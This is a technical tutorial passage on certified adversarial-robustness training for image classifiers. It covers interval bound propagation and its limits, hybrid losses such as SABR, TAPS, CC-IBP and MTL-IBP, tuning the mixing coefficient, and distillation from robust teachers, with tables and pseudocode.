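At ε = 0.2, IBP's lower bound on z is 0.4 − 0.6·c and the true minimum is 0.4 − 0.2·c.

| c | IBP lower bound | True minimum | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

Lowering c improves both the true worst case and the IBP bound, but it improves the IBP bound three times as fast. Gradient descent on the IBP loss therefore pushes this weight down much more strongly than the true worst case would justify. At c = 0 the bounds are exact, but the network can no longer use the difference between its two inputs, which in a real image might be an edge that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

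Mao and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks. A small gradient step on the extra loss from ε > 0 never lowers tightness, under conditions on how strongly the two boxes respond to the weights. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a small ReLU network, tightness after IBP training rose with ε. Gowal and colleagues saw an effect of the same pressure in the first-layer filters, which were extremely sparse after IBP training.

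The effect of high tightness on certified accuracy depends on the radius. Mao and colleagues found that forcing high tightness reduced both certified and clean accuracy at radii up to about 1.3/255. From about 2.6/255 upwards, it raised certified accuracy, because better bounds gained more images than worse classification lost. Networks can also be certifiable without high tightness. On the same four-layer network at 2/255, IBP training reached a tightness of 0.80 and a certified accuracy of 51.3%, while IBP-R, which adds an attack to the loss, reached 62.0% with a tightness of 0.03, using a stronger verifier.

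### Width and depth

Extra layers hurt IBP training more than extra neurons do, because they loosen the initial bounds much faster and training has to compensate by restricting the weights. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify rose up to seven layers and then fell, even though deeper networks can represent more functions. When they instead made CNN7 up to 16 times as wide, the share kept rising, with diminishing returns.

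They also show why narrow layers are a problem. Suppose the data have d dimensions but vary along only k directions. A linear layer with k neurons can compress each point and the next layer can restore it perfectly, but a box around the inputs becomes wider. If the k directions are random and d is large, the smallest box around the restored inputs is about √(2k/π) times as wide as the original box, and the IBP box is about 2k/π times as wide. With k = 100, these factors are 8 and 64. A layer with d neurons could copy its input and would not widen the box.

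On test images, greater width helps only slightly. Doubling the width of CNN7 raised the certified accuracy of IBP training from 55.85% to 56.18% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 19.46% to 19.92% on TinyImageNet, but lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### What two theorems say about the limits

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network for which IBP's output interval on every box in the region matches the function's true range on that box to within the tolerance. The theorem does not limit the size of the network or cover training. According to Mao and colleagues, a separate proof from 2022 shows that IBP training converges to a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough.

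*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves an apparently opposite result for three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2, where the middle point has a different label from the other two. Each point can have a robust radius of up to 1, where the regions around neighbouring points touch. But for any ReLU network, whatever its shape, there is a radius below 1 at which IBP fails to certify at least one of the points.

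The following family of networks shows how the two results fit together:

z(x) = 1 − s·ReLU(x − 1 + 1/s) − s·ReLU(−x − 1 + 1/s)

For any s of at least 1, z is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so the network is robust at all three points for every radius below 1. But at the middle point, IBP's bounds allow both ReLUs to reach their maximum at once, so it certifies only radii below 1 − 1/(2s). This limit is 0.5 when s = 1 and 0.95 when s = 10. For any particular radius below 1, a large enough s gives a network that IBP can certify, as Baader and colleagues' theorem would suggest, but no single network in the family can be certified for all such radii.

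Mirman and colleagues have a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. If points with alternating labels are 2 apart on a line, no such network lets IBP certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them at radius α. For α = 0.5, this rules out certifying nine or more points. This result is also consistent with the approximation theorem, because the restriction does not apply to deeper networks, and other researchers have shown that two hidden layers are enough for such a theorem.

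Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, which seems too strong. The three-point result depends on regions that come arbitrarily close to each other. If images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, there is space between their boxes, so a continuous function can separate them and a network that IBP can certify exists. The theorems do not establish how large that network would have to be, whether training can find it, or how well it would classify new images.

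### Faults during training

An exploding loss usually appears early in the ramp-up. Some increase is normal because a larger ε makes the task harder. Losses are therefore comparable only at the same ε. If the loss jumps to hundreds or overflows, the average interval width in each layer will show where the bounds start to blow up. A layer whose intervals are many times wider than those of the layer before it needs batch normalisation or smaller initial weights. A longer ramp-up, L_tight or CROWN-IBP bounds can also help.

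When the network collapses to a constant prediction, the loss stops falling near log K, where K is the number of classes (about 2.30 for ten classes and 5.30 for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet). Clean and certified accuracy both equal the share of the most common class, because a constant prediction is perfectly robust. Before the collapse, the share of ReLUs that are off for every input in the box often climbs towards 100% in some layer. The network seldom recovers, since dead neurons pass back no gradient. Restarting with a slower ramp-up, a higher κ, or L_relu is better than continuing to train.

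Low clean accuracy from over-regularisation is harder to recognise, because the training curves look normal. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 49.49% after IBP training, compared with 79.67% after PGD training and 83.34% after ordinary training. An over-regularised network also does badly on the training images, which distinguishes this fault from overfitting. The simplest remedy is to raise the final κ to 0.5, and a wider network or a smaller training radius can improve clean accuracy a little more. On MNIST, the clean error was 1.06% after training at ε = 0.2 and 1.66% after training at 0.4. At small radii these adjustments are not enough, and the methods with much higher clean accuracy replace part of the IBP loss with the loss at an attacked input.

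## Combining an attack with interval bounds in one training loss

Adversarially trained networks are hard to certify, even with a complete verifier. IBP-trained networks are easy to certify but less accurate. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an IBP-trained CNN7 reached 52.85% certified accuracy but only 66.84% clean accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* notes that all the current leading certified training methods for ReLU networks combine an attack with interval bounds.

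*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) explains how loose bounds lower clean accuracy. Suppose IBP gives a logit difference an interval with centre c and radius r, so its lower bound is c − r. If the lowest such bound is well below zero, the IBP loss is roughly r − c. Training can reduce this loss by raising c, which improves classification, or by shrinking r, which makes the network less sensitive to its input. With loose bounds r is large, so much of the training goes into shrinking it. On CIFAR-10, the gradients of the IBP loss and the clean loss had an average cosine similarity of 0.56. For SABR, the combined loss the paper proposes, it was 0.81.

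### Three precursors

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, by Balunovic and Vechev, introduced COLT, which runs the attack inside the verifier's approximation of the network. COLT starts with PGD training of the whole network and then freezes one more layer at each stage, beginning at the input. Affine arithmetic gives a region that contains every possible output of the frozen layers. An attack searches this region for the point with the highest loss, and the remaining layers train on that point. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached 78.4% clean and 60.5% certified accuracy, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best concurrent method.

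*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) attributes COLT's limits to its frozen layers. The attack's gradient doesn't reach these layers, so they are never trained to give tight bounds. The later layers are only trained to tolerate the loose bounds. Certification then needs a slow exact solver, and training a four-layer network takes almost two days.

Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, minimise the RS-FGSM loss and the IBP loss together, because the first is a lower bound on the worst-case loss and the second is an upper bound. Their method, AdvIBP, balances the two losses using the directions of their gradients. If the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, the update follows the bisector, which should reduce both losses. Otherwise, AdvIBP prioritises one loss and removes the part of its gradient that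 would raise the other. The adversarial loss mostly has priority early in training and the IBP loss later.

Compared with a plain sum of the two losses, this reduced the error under IBP verification by 9.1% to 31.9%. But the plain sum is only one of many possible weightings. In 2023, De Palma and colleagues obtained better results than AdvIBP on every benchmark with a tuned, fixed weight, although they also used better initialisation and regularisation.

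De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, use interval bounds only as a penalty. Their method, IBP-R, attacks over a box at least 1.6 times as wide as the target box and adds

(ρ/2) · Σ over undecided ReLUs of |l|·u

where l and u are the IBP bounds on a ReLU's input and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. An undecided ReLU can be on or off within the box, and |l|·u/2 is the area of the triangle with which many verifiers enclose it. IBP-R drops the penalty for images on which the attack succeeds, since there is nothing to certify there. At 2/255 it matched COLT's accuracy with less than a third of the training time. At 8/255, however, both methods certified only about 28% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 35% for plain IBP training.

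### SABR: interval bounds on a small box

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions) was the first of these methods to do well at both radii. It computes interval bounds for only a small part of the allowed box, chosen with an attack. The over-approximation coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of that part:

1. Run PGD on the full box B(x, ε) to find an attacked input x_adv.
2. Clip x_adv to the box of radius (1 − α)ε around x, which gives a centre x_c.
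3. Propagate the small box B(x_c, αε) with IBP and compute the loss at the resulting lower bounds.

The clipping keeps the small box inside the full one. It moves each input value by at most αε, so the small box still contains x_adv. The SABR loss equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1. For α between 0 and 1, it is an upper bound on the loss at every input in the small box, but the worst input in the full box may lie outside the small one, so the SABR loss can be lower than the worst-case loss.

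For the two-input network from the section on interval arithmetic, the attack at ε = 0.2 returns (0.4, 0.2). With α = 0.5, clipping moves this point to (0.5, 0.3), the center of a small box with radius 0.1. Over that box, a1 is at most 0.4 and a2 is at least 0.6, so the lower bound on z is 1.5·0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0. For comparison, the IBP lower bound over the full box is −0.2, and z is 0.2 at the attacked input.

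In deeper networks, shrinking the input box reduces looseness more than proportionally, so a box a tenth as wide gives an output interval less than a tenth as wide. An affine layer widens small and large boxes by the same factor, between 10 and 100 in most layers that Müller and colleagues measured. But a ReLU whose input interval has a negative centre shrinks a small interval proportionally more than a large one. With a centre of −1, for example, an interval of radius 0.5 produces only the output 0, while an interval of radius 2 produces outputs from 0 to 1. Trained networks have more ReLUs with negative centres than with positive ones, and Müller and colleagues prove that, under a condition of this kind, the average output width of a ReLU layer grows faster than its input width.

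SABR networks fall between IBP-trained and PGD-trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP over the full box left 1.2% of ReLUs undecided after IBP training, 3.7% after SABR training and 65.5% after PGD training.

Müller and colleagues also trained networks with α from 0.0125 to 1 and certified them with several verifiers. At α = 1, the choice of verifier hardly mattered. As α fell, clean accuracy rose and IBP-certified accuracy dropped quickly, while the accuracy certified by a complete verifier first rose and then fell. SABR therefore needs a strong verifier to benefit from its less restricted weights.

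### TAPS: bounds in the first layers, an attack in the rest

TAPS, from Mao and colleagues, splits the network into earlier and later layers. IBP propagates the full input box through the earlier layers and gives an interval for each of their outputs. PGD then searches this inner box for the point that most harms classification by the later layers. The inner box is too large, which tends to make the loss too high, but this partly offsets the underestimate that results when PGD misses the worst point.

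Unlike COLT, TAPS trains all the layers together. This requires a rule for how the attacked point changes when the bounds of the inner box move. Let v be one coordinate of the attacked point and [l, u] its interval. TAPS sets

rate of change of v with l = max(0, 1 − 2(v − l)/(u − l))

with a mirrored rule for u. If the attack ends on the lower bound, the full gradient passes to that bound. The share falls to zero at the middle of the interval. Mao and colleagues tried a stricter rule that passes gradient only when v lies exactly on a bound, but it trained poorly, because many attacked points lie inside the box.

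TAPS also runs a separate attack for each wrong class. A single attack on the cross-entropy searches for one point with high loss, and can miss a point where a particular wrong class scores higher than the correct one. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, with one ReLU layer after the split, training with the single attack gave only 31.47% clean accuracy, while training with separate attacks gave 97.94% clean and 93.62% certified accuracy.

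The result can be below or above the true minimum, which is z = 0.2 in the two-input network. Suppose we split this network just before the ReLUs. IBP gives the input of the first ReLU the range −0.2 to 0.6. If the attack starts with this input above 0, it ends at z = −0.2, the same as the IBP bound. If the input starts below 0, the ReLU is off and the input has no gradient, so the attack ends at z = 0.4. This happens for a quarter of uniformly random starts.

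To keep the network certifiable, the full training loss multiplies the TAPS loss by the IBP loss. An image that IBP certifies comfortably then contributes little. A further weight sets how strongly the gradient of the TAPS loss counts relative to that of the IBP loss. Mao and colleagues varied it on MNIST at ε = 0.3:

| Weight on the TAPS gradient | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average certification time |
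|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss alone | 97.60% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
| 1 | 97.86% | 93.36% | 4.5 s |
| 5 | 97.94% | 93.62% | 6.9 s |
| 10 | 98.25% | 93.02% | 15.7 s |
| 20 | 98.75% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS loss alone | 98.5% | 17.5% | 817.1 s |

The last two rows cover only the images that the verifier could process in two days. Up to a weight of 5, relying more on the attack improves both accuracies. Beyond that, certified accuracy falls and certification takes much longer.

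The position of the split has a similar effect. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, attacking more layers raised clean accuracy. It also let a complete verifier certify more images, until the attacked part became large. At 8/255, certified accuracy was highest with only one ReLU layer in the attacked part. STAPS, a variant, starts from SABR's small box instead of the full one, which loosens the restrictions on both early and late layers.

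### Mixing the two ends directly

De Palma and colleagues showed in 2023 that much simpler combinations work as well. They compute the logit differences z_adv at an attacked input and the IBP lower bounds z_low over the full box, then mix them in one of three ways. With L for the cross-entropy as a function of the logit differences:

CC-IBP = L( (1 − α)·z_adv + α·z_low )

MTL-IBP = (1 − α)·L(z_adv) + α·L(z_low)

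Exp-IBP = L(z_adv)^(1−α) · L(z_low)^α

CC stands for "convex combination", in this case of the logit differences. MTL stands for "multi-task learning", because the formula treats resistance to attacks and certifiability as two tasks. Exp-IBP has α in the exponents, which amounts to averaging the logarithms of the losses.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it meets four conditions:

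- For every α from 0 to 1, the loss lies between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.
- The loss is continuous in α and increases with it.
- At α = 0 it equals the adversarial loss.
- At α = 1 it equals the IBP loss.

All three mixtures and SABR are expressive. The TAPS loss alone is not, because the failed attack in the example gives a loss of 0.51, below the adversarial loss of 0.60.

For the two-input network at ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5, with the loss ln(1 + e^(−z)), the values are:

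| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | z = 0.2 | 0.598 |
| IBP | z = −0.2 | 0.798 |
| MTL-IBP | average of 0.598 and 0.798 | 0.698 |
| CC-IBP | z = (0.2 − 0.2)/2 = 0 | 0.693 |
| Exp-IBP | square root of 0.598 · 0.798 | 0.691 |
| SABR, half-size box | z = 0 | 0.693 |

SABR and CC-IBP give the same result here for every α, because both use z = 0.2 − 0.4α. In a deep network they differ, because SABR's bound does not change linearly with the size of the box.

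MTL-IBP is the largest of the three mixtures in the table, and neither of the others can ever exceed it. The proof uses the inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means. For positive p and q,

p^(1−α) · q^α ≤ (1 − α)·p + α·q

If p is the adversarial loss and q is the IBP loss, the left side is Exp-IBP and the right side is MTL-IBP, which proves the first case.

For CC-IBP, let a_i = e^(−z_i) at the attacked input and let b_i be the same expression at the IBP lower bound. Write A = 1 + Σ a_i and B = 1 + Σ b_i. The rules for logarithms and exponents give

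CC-IBP = log( 1 + Σ a_i^(1−α) · b_i^α )

MTL-IBP = log( A^(1−α) · B^α )

So we need to show that the first expression inside a logarithm is at most the second. Dividing the first by the second gives the sum

(1/A)^(1−α) · (1/B)^α + Σ (a_i/A)^(1−α) · (b_i/B)^α

The inequality above bounds the first term by (1 − α)/A + α/B and each of the others by (1 − α)·a_i/A + α·b_i/B. These bounds add up to (1 − α)·A/A + α·B/B = 1, so the ratio is at most 1 and the CC-IBP loss cannot exceed the MTL-IBP loss.

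The three mixtures are almost equal in the example because its bounds are fairly tight, but the bounds on a trained network can be very loose at small radii. If a logit difference is 3 at the attacked input but has an IBP lower bound of −50, the adversarial loss is 0.049 and the IBP loss is 50. The last column of the next table uses the values of α that De Palma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

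| Loss | Value at α = 0.01 | Value at the chosen α |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 0.548 | 0.248 (α = 0.004) |
| CC-IBP | 0.081 | 0.081 (α = 0.01) |
| Exp-IBP | 0.052 | 0.094 (α = 0.095) |

At α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is about ten times the adversarial loss, while the Exp-IBP loss is almost equal to it. The gradients also differ. A small rise in the lower bound reduces MTL-IBP about 13 times as much as CC-IBP, because CC-IBP gives little weight to a class whose logit is already far below the correct class's on the attacked input. A value of α that works for one mixture can therefore be much too large or too small for another.

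### One training step

The following pseudocode shows one step with randomly started FGSM as the attack. CE(z) stands for log(1 + Σ e^(−z_i)).

```
given: images x, labels y, network f, current radius ε,
       coefficient α, weight penalty λ

# 1. Attack, with BatchNorm's stored statistics
start = x + uniform noise between −ε and ε
g     = gradient of the loss at start, with respect to start
x_adv = clip(start + 10·ε·sign(g), x − ε, x + ε)

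# 2. Logit differences at the attacked images
z_adv = f_y(x_adv) − f_i(x_adv)          for each wrong class i

# 3. IBP lower bounds over the full box
#    (last layer merged with the subtraction)
z_low = IBP lower bound on f_y − f_i, for each wrong class i

# 4. Combine
CC-IBP:   loss = CE((1 − α)·z_adv + α·z_low)
MTL-IBP:  loss = (1 − α)·CE(z_adv) + α·CE(z_low)
Exp-IBP:  loss = CE(z_adv)^(1 − α) · CE(z_low)^α

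# 5. Update
total = mean of loss over the batch + λ · (sum of |weights|)
update the weights with the gradient of total, holding x_adv fixed
```

The radius ε grows during the ramp-up, but α stays constant. De Palma and colleagues also add the two penalties of Shi and colleagues from the previous section during this phase. Penalising the absolute values of the weights (ℓ1 regularisation) helps in most settings because networks with fewer and smaller nonzero weights are easier to verify.

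Steps 2 and 3 have to use the same BatchNorm statistics, or the two ends come from different networks. De Palma and colleagues take the statistics from the attacked images. With shared statistics and an attack that stays in the box, z_low can exceed z_adv only by rounding error, so a simple assertion in the code catches many mistakes.

That check does not apply to their CIFAR-10 runs at 2/255, which use a radius of 4.2/255 for the attack but only 2/255 for the bounds. The larger attack radius gives the adversarial part more influence. SABR achieves a similar effect at this radius by multiplying its intervals by 0.8 before each ReLU. In both cases, the inequalities between the losses at the target radius may no longer hold.

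### How strong the attack needs to be

De Palma and colleagues used a single-step attack with a random start on every benchmark except CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where they used eight-step PGD. The single step has length 10ε, but any length above 2ε gives the same result, because the step leaves the box from any starting point and clipping puts each value with a nonzero gradient on the boundary. The random start therefore affects only where the attack computes its gradient.

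They also compared the attacks directly on CIFAR-10. In the rows without an attack, the clean image takes the place of the attacked one.

| Radius and loss | Attack | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, CC-IBP | none | 82.12% | 38.80% | 2.6 h |
| | single step | 80.22% | 62.94% | 3.0 h |
| | 8-step PGD | 80.09% | 63.78% | 4.9 h |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | none | 81.22% | 36.09% | 2.6 h |
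| | single step | 79.70% | 62.67% | 3.0 h |
| | 8-step PGD | 80.11% | 63.24% | 4.9 h |
| 8/255, CC-IBP | none | 57.95% | 33.21% | 4.1 h |
| | single step | 53.71% | 35.27% | 4.8 h |
| | 8-step PGD | 53.12% | 35.17% | 7.8 h |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | none | 55.62% | 33.62% | 4.0 h |
| | single step | 53.35% | 35.44% | 4.7 h |
| | 8-step PGD | 53.30% | 35.19% | 7.9 h |

Using some attack matters much more than using a strong one. At 2/255, the single step adds 24 to 27 points of certified accuracy, even though the runs without an attack used a larger α to make verification easier. Going from one step to eight adds less than a point and increases training time by over 60%. At 8/255, the extra steps bring no benefit. Across repeated CC-IBP runs at that radius, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.29 points, so the small differences between the two attacks may be due to chance.

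The size of α is a likely reason for the contrast. Interval bounds contribute much of the training for robustness when α = 0.5, but most of it has to come from the attack when α is near 0.01, so using a weak attack then reduces robustness more.

TAPS is similarly insensitive to attack strength. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, certified accuracy was 93.36% with one attack step, 93.62% with 20 and 93.46% with 100. A single step is therefore a good default, especially while tuning. Eight steps are worth trying for a final run at a small radius if half a percentage point of certified accuracy justifies the extra time.

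Lengthening the attack's single step from 1.25ε to 10ε lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0 points and raised certified accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points, across both losses and both radii. Neither step length led to catastrophic overfitting, and De Palma and colleagues attribute its absence to the interval bounds in the loss.

The more elaborate methods take longer to train. De Palma and colleagues collected these times for CIFAR-10:

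| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | not listed | 2.6 h |
| IBP-R | not listed | 1.6 h |
| CC-IBP and MTL-IBP | 4.9 h | 4.7–4.8 h |
| SABR | not listed | 7.3 h |
| STAPS | 39 h | 7.5 h |
| COLT | 39 h | 9.7 h |
| AdvIBP | 147 h | 147 h |

The training times come from different papers and different hardware, so only large differences between them are informative. Exp-IBP takes as long to train as the other two mixtures, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP. On ImageNet64, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP needed about four days on one graphics card.

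### Choosing α

The best α depends on the radius, the loss and the verifier. De Palma and colleagues settled on these values:

| Benchmark | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | not run |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | not run |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

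For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an α of about 0.5 is a reasonable start for all three losses. At 2/255, good values are between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP and near 0.01 for CC-IBP. Exp-IBP is harder to tune at 2/255 because it works well only in a narrow range around 0.1. The ImageNet64 values may be too high because, to save time, De Palma and colleagues ran the complete verifier only on ImageNet64 networks with α of at least 0.05.

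The radius matters because complete verifiers can make up for loose interval bounds when the radius is small. At large radii they resolve few of the cases that IBP leaves undecided, so training has to make the bounds tight. For the same reason, a network that will be checked only with a fast incomplete verifier needs a larger α.

When α is too small, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are both high, but the verifier times out on many images, so certified accuracy falls far below accuracy under attack. The TAPS loss without its IBP factor is an extreme case, with 94.5% accuracy under attack and 17.5% certified accuracy. When α is too large, the network resembles one from plain IBP training. Its clean accuracy is low, and IBP alone certifies nearly as many images as branch-and-bound does.

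A network trained for a small radius can be well tuned even if IBP certifies nothing. The CC-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 0.00% with interval bounds and 63.78% with branch-and-bound. A small gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack does not prove that α is right. Fan and Li point out that a ReLU network with only positive weights would have almost no gap, although it would be a poor classifier.

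A method can perform well below its potential if its hyperparameters are poorly chosen. Müller and colleagues trained SABR on TinyImageNet with α = 0.4 and reached 28.85% clean and 20.46% certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues lowered α to 0.01, raised the ℓ1 penalty from 0.000001 to 0.00005, and reached 38.68% clean and 25.85% certified accuracy. They changed both settings at once, so the improvement may not be due to α alone.

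De Palma and colleagues tuned α and the ℓ1 penalty by hand, searching first for the right order of magnitude and then for the leading digit. For their main results, they compared settings on the evaluation images themselves, which is common in the field but makes the reported accuracies somewhat optimistic. In a separate study, they used a sounder procedure, holding out 20% of the training images and picking the α with the lowest sum of clean and verified loss on them. This selected 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.007 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, and 0.5 and 0.3, respectively, at 8/255.

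Tuning α alone may miss the best networks. Kaulen and colleagues searched over α together with the learning rate, the training schedule, the ℓ1 penalty and the attack's radius, step size and number of steps. They found networks that beat many published ones on both accuracies, and concluded that the tradeoff depends on interactions among several of these settings. To limit computation, they scored each candidate with a fast incomplete verifier and ran complete verification only at the end.

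### Closeness to the worst-case loss

Müller et al. designed SABR, and Mao et al. designed TAPS, to approximate the worst-case loss more closely. On a small MNIST network, where an exact solver could compute that loss, SABR's average error was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. Certified accuracy improved in the same order, which suggests that the better approximation caused the improvement.

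De Palma and colleagues tested this idea by varying α within each method. They trained CNN7 networks on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with five values of α per method and radius. The exact worst-case loss was out of reach, so they ran branch-and-bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference of 100 held-out images and used the resulting upper bound instead. For each method they then compared two choices of α: the one with the lowest sum of clean and branch-and-bound loss, and the one whose training loss came closest to the branch-and-bound loss. After retraining on all the training images, the test results were:

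| Radius and method | Lowest total loss: clean / certified | Closest approximation: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, CC-IBP | 79.95% / 63.70% | 81.93% / 61.12% |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 79.26% / 63.33% | 79.86% / 62.43% |
| 2/255, SABR | 79.69% / 63.33% | 81.48% / 60.01% |
| 8/255, CC-IBP | 53.62% / 35.11% | 51.45% / 35.29% |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 57.15% / 33.84% | 57.15% / 33.84% |
| 8/255, SABR | 57.23% / 33.47% | 51.95% / 35.01% |

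At 2/255, the training loss closest to the branch-and-bound loss gave lower certified accuracy than a training loss above it, with all three methods. Any loss above the branch-and-bound loss is also above the true worst-case loss. At 8/255, the better networks came from training losses below the branch-and-bound loss, except with MTL-IBP, where the same α gave both the closest approximation and the better network.

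The evidence at 8/255 is weaker. Branch-and-bound may be far from the true value there, and for CC-IBP and SABR the closest approximation gave lower clean accuracy but higher certified accuracy, rather than lowering both. Some of the differences are small, and the approximation errors were computed on only 100 images. The results show that closeness is an unreliable guide for choosing α, but they do not rule out that it helps in some settings.

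In their SABR runs at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues let the attack and the small box range over a radius of 4.2/255, so the small box could lie entirely outside the region where the network had to be robust. With α = 0.01, SABR still reached 63.33% certified accuracy, slightly above the 62.84% in its original paper. Covering the worst allowed input therefore cannot be the main reason SABR works. De Palma and colleagues credit the ability to adjust the loss between the attack loss and the interval-bound loss, since CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR perform similarly once tuned.

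## Adding an adversarially trained teacher

Networks trained with combined losses still have much lower clean accuracy than adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CNN7 classifies about 80% of clean images correctly after CC-IBP training and 88% after PGD training. Two methods from 2026, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, use the PGD-trained network to help train the certifiable one.

Both rely on knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs or internal values of a trained teacher network. These values carry more information than a label, such as how much a particular cat looks like a dog.

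In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) used distillation to transfer robustness from large networks to small ones. In certified training, the teacher usually has the same architecture as the student, and the aim is to train a student that is easier to verify.

### Why an uncertifiable teacher can help

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, introduced CC-Dist and compared its students with their teachers:

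| Benchmark | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
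| ImageNet64, 1/255 | teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| | student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

The last column covers only 500 images because branch-and-bound takes so long on the teachers. This is why the TinyImageNet student's certified accuracy can be higher than its accuracy under AutoAttack. The first 500 ImageNet64 images seem unusually hard, since the student's certified accuracy on the full test set is 13.96%.

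The teachers withstand more attacks than the students, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about them except on TinyImageNet. The teacher's weights make its bounds loose. The student learns to compute similar values with its own weights, while the IBP term in its loss keeps its bounds tight enough to verify. The certificate covers only the student, so a bad teacher can reduce the student's accuracy but cannot invalidate a proof.

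The teacher needs to be robust. When De Palma used an ordinarily trained teacher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's clean accuracy stayed at about 81.5%, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% achieved without a teacher.

### CC-Dist: matching features over the whole box

CC-Dist compares features, the values that enter the last affine layer. CNN7 normally has 512 of them. Let h_i(x′) be the student's feature i at input x′, and t_i the teacher's feature i at the clean image. Ideally, the student's features would stay close to the teacher's for every allowed input, which means keeping this loss small:

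worst-case feature loss = max over x′ in B(x, ε) of Σ_i (h_i(x′) − t_i)²

This maximum is as hard to compute as the worst-case classification loss, but it also lies between two bounds. The value at an attacked input is a lower bound. If IBP gives feature i the interval from l_i to u_i, an upper bound is

Σ_i max( (l_i − t_i)², (u_i − t_i)² )

The squared distance from t_i is largest at one end of the interval. Using each feature's worst value can only raise the sum, even if no single input produces all of these values.

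CC-Dist moves between the two bounds by shrinking each interval towards the attacked features:

l_i(α) = (1 − α)·h_i(x_adv) + α·l_i

u_i(α) = (1 − α)·h_i(x_adv) + α·u_i

The full loss, with a coefficient β for the teacher's influence, is

CC-IBP loss + β · Σ_i max( (l_i(α) − t_i)², (u_i(α) − t_i)² )

Both parts use the same α. Because the last layer is affine, applying the IBP rule to the shrunken feature intervals gives exactly the mixed logit differences of CC-IBP. In all the main experiments, De Palma set β to 5 divided by the number of features, so the method adds no coefficient that needs tuning.

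In the two-input network at ε = 0.2, the features a1 and a2 are 0.2 and 0.6 at the attacked input, and their IBP intervals are [0, 0.6] and [0.6, 1.4]. With α = 0.5, the intervals shrink to [0.1, 0.4] and [0.6, 1.0]. The lower bound on z is then 0, the same as for CC-IBP. If the teacher's features are 0.1 and 1.2, the feature loss is 0.37 at α = 0, 0.45 at α = 0.5 and 0.61 at α = 1.

### What CC-Dist gains

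De Palma trained CNN7 with and without the teacher in the same code, six times each. The teachers were also CNN7 networks, trained with ten-step PGD. These are the averages on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |

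On ImageNet64, the average gains were 2.21 points in clean accuracy and 0.56 points in certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only clean accuracy clearly improved. In the first run, it rose from 54.46% to 55.13%, while certified accuracy went from 35.42% to 35.52%. De Palma attributes the smaller benefit to the larger difference between teacher and student at this radius.

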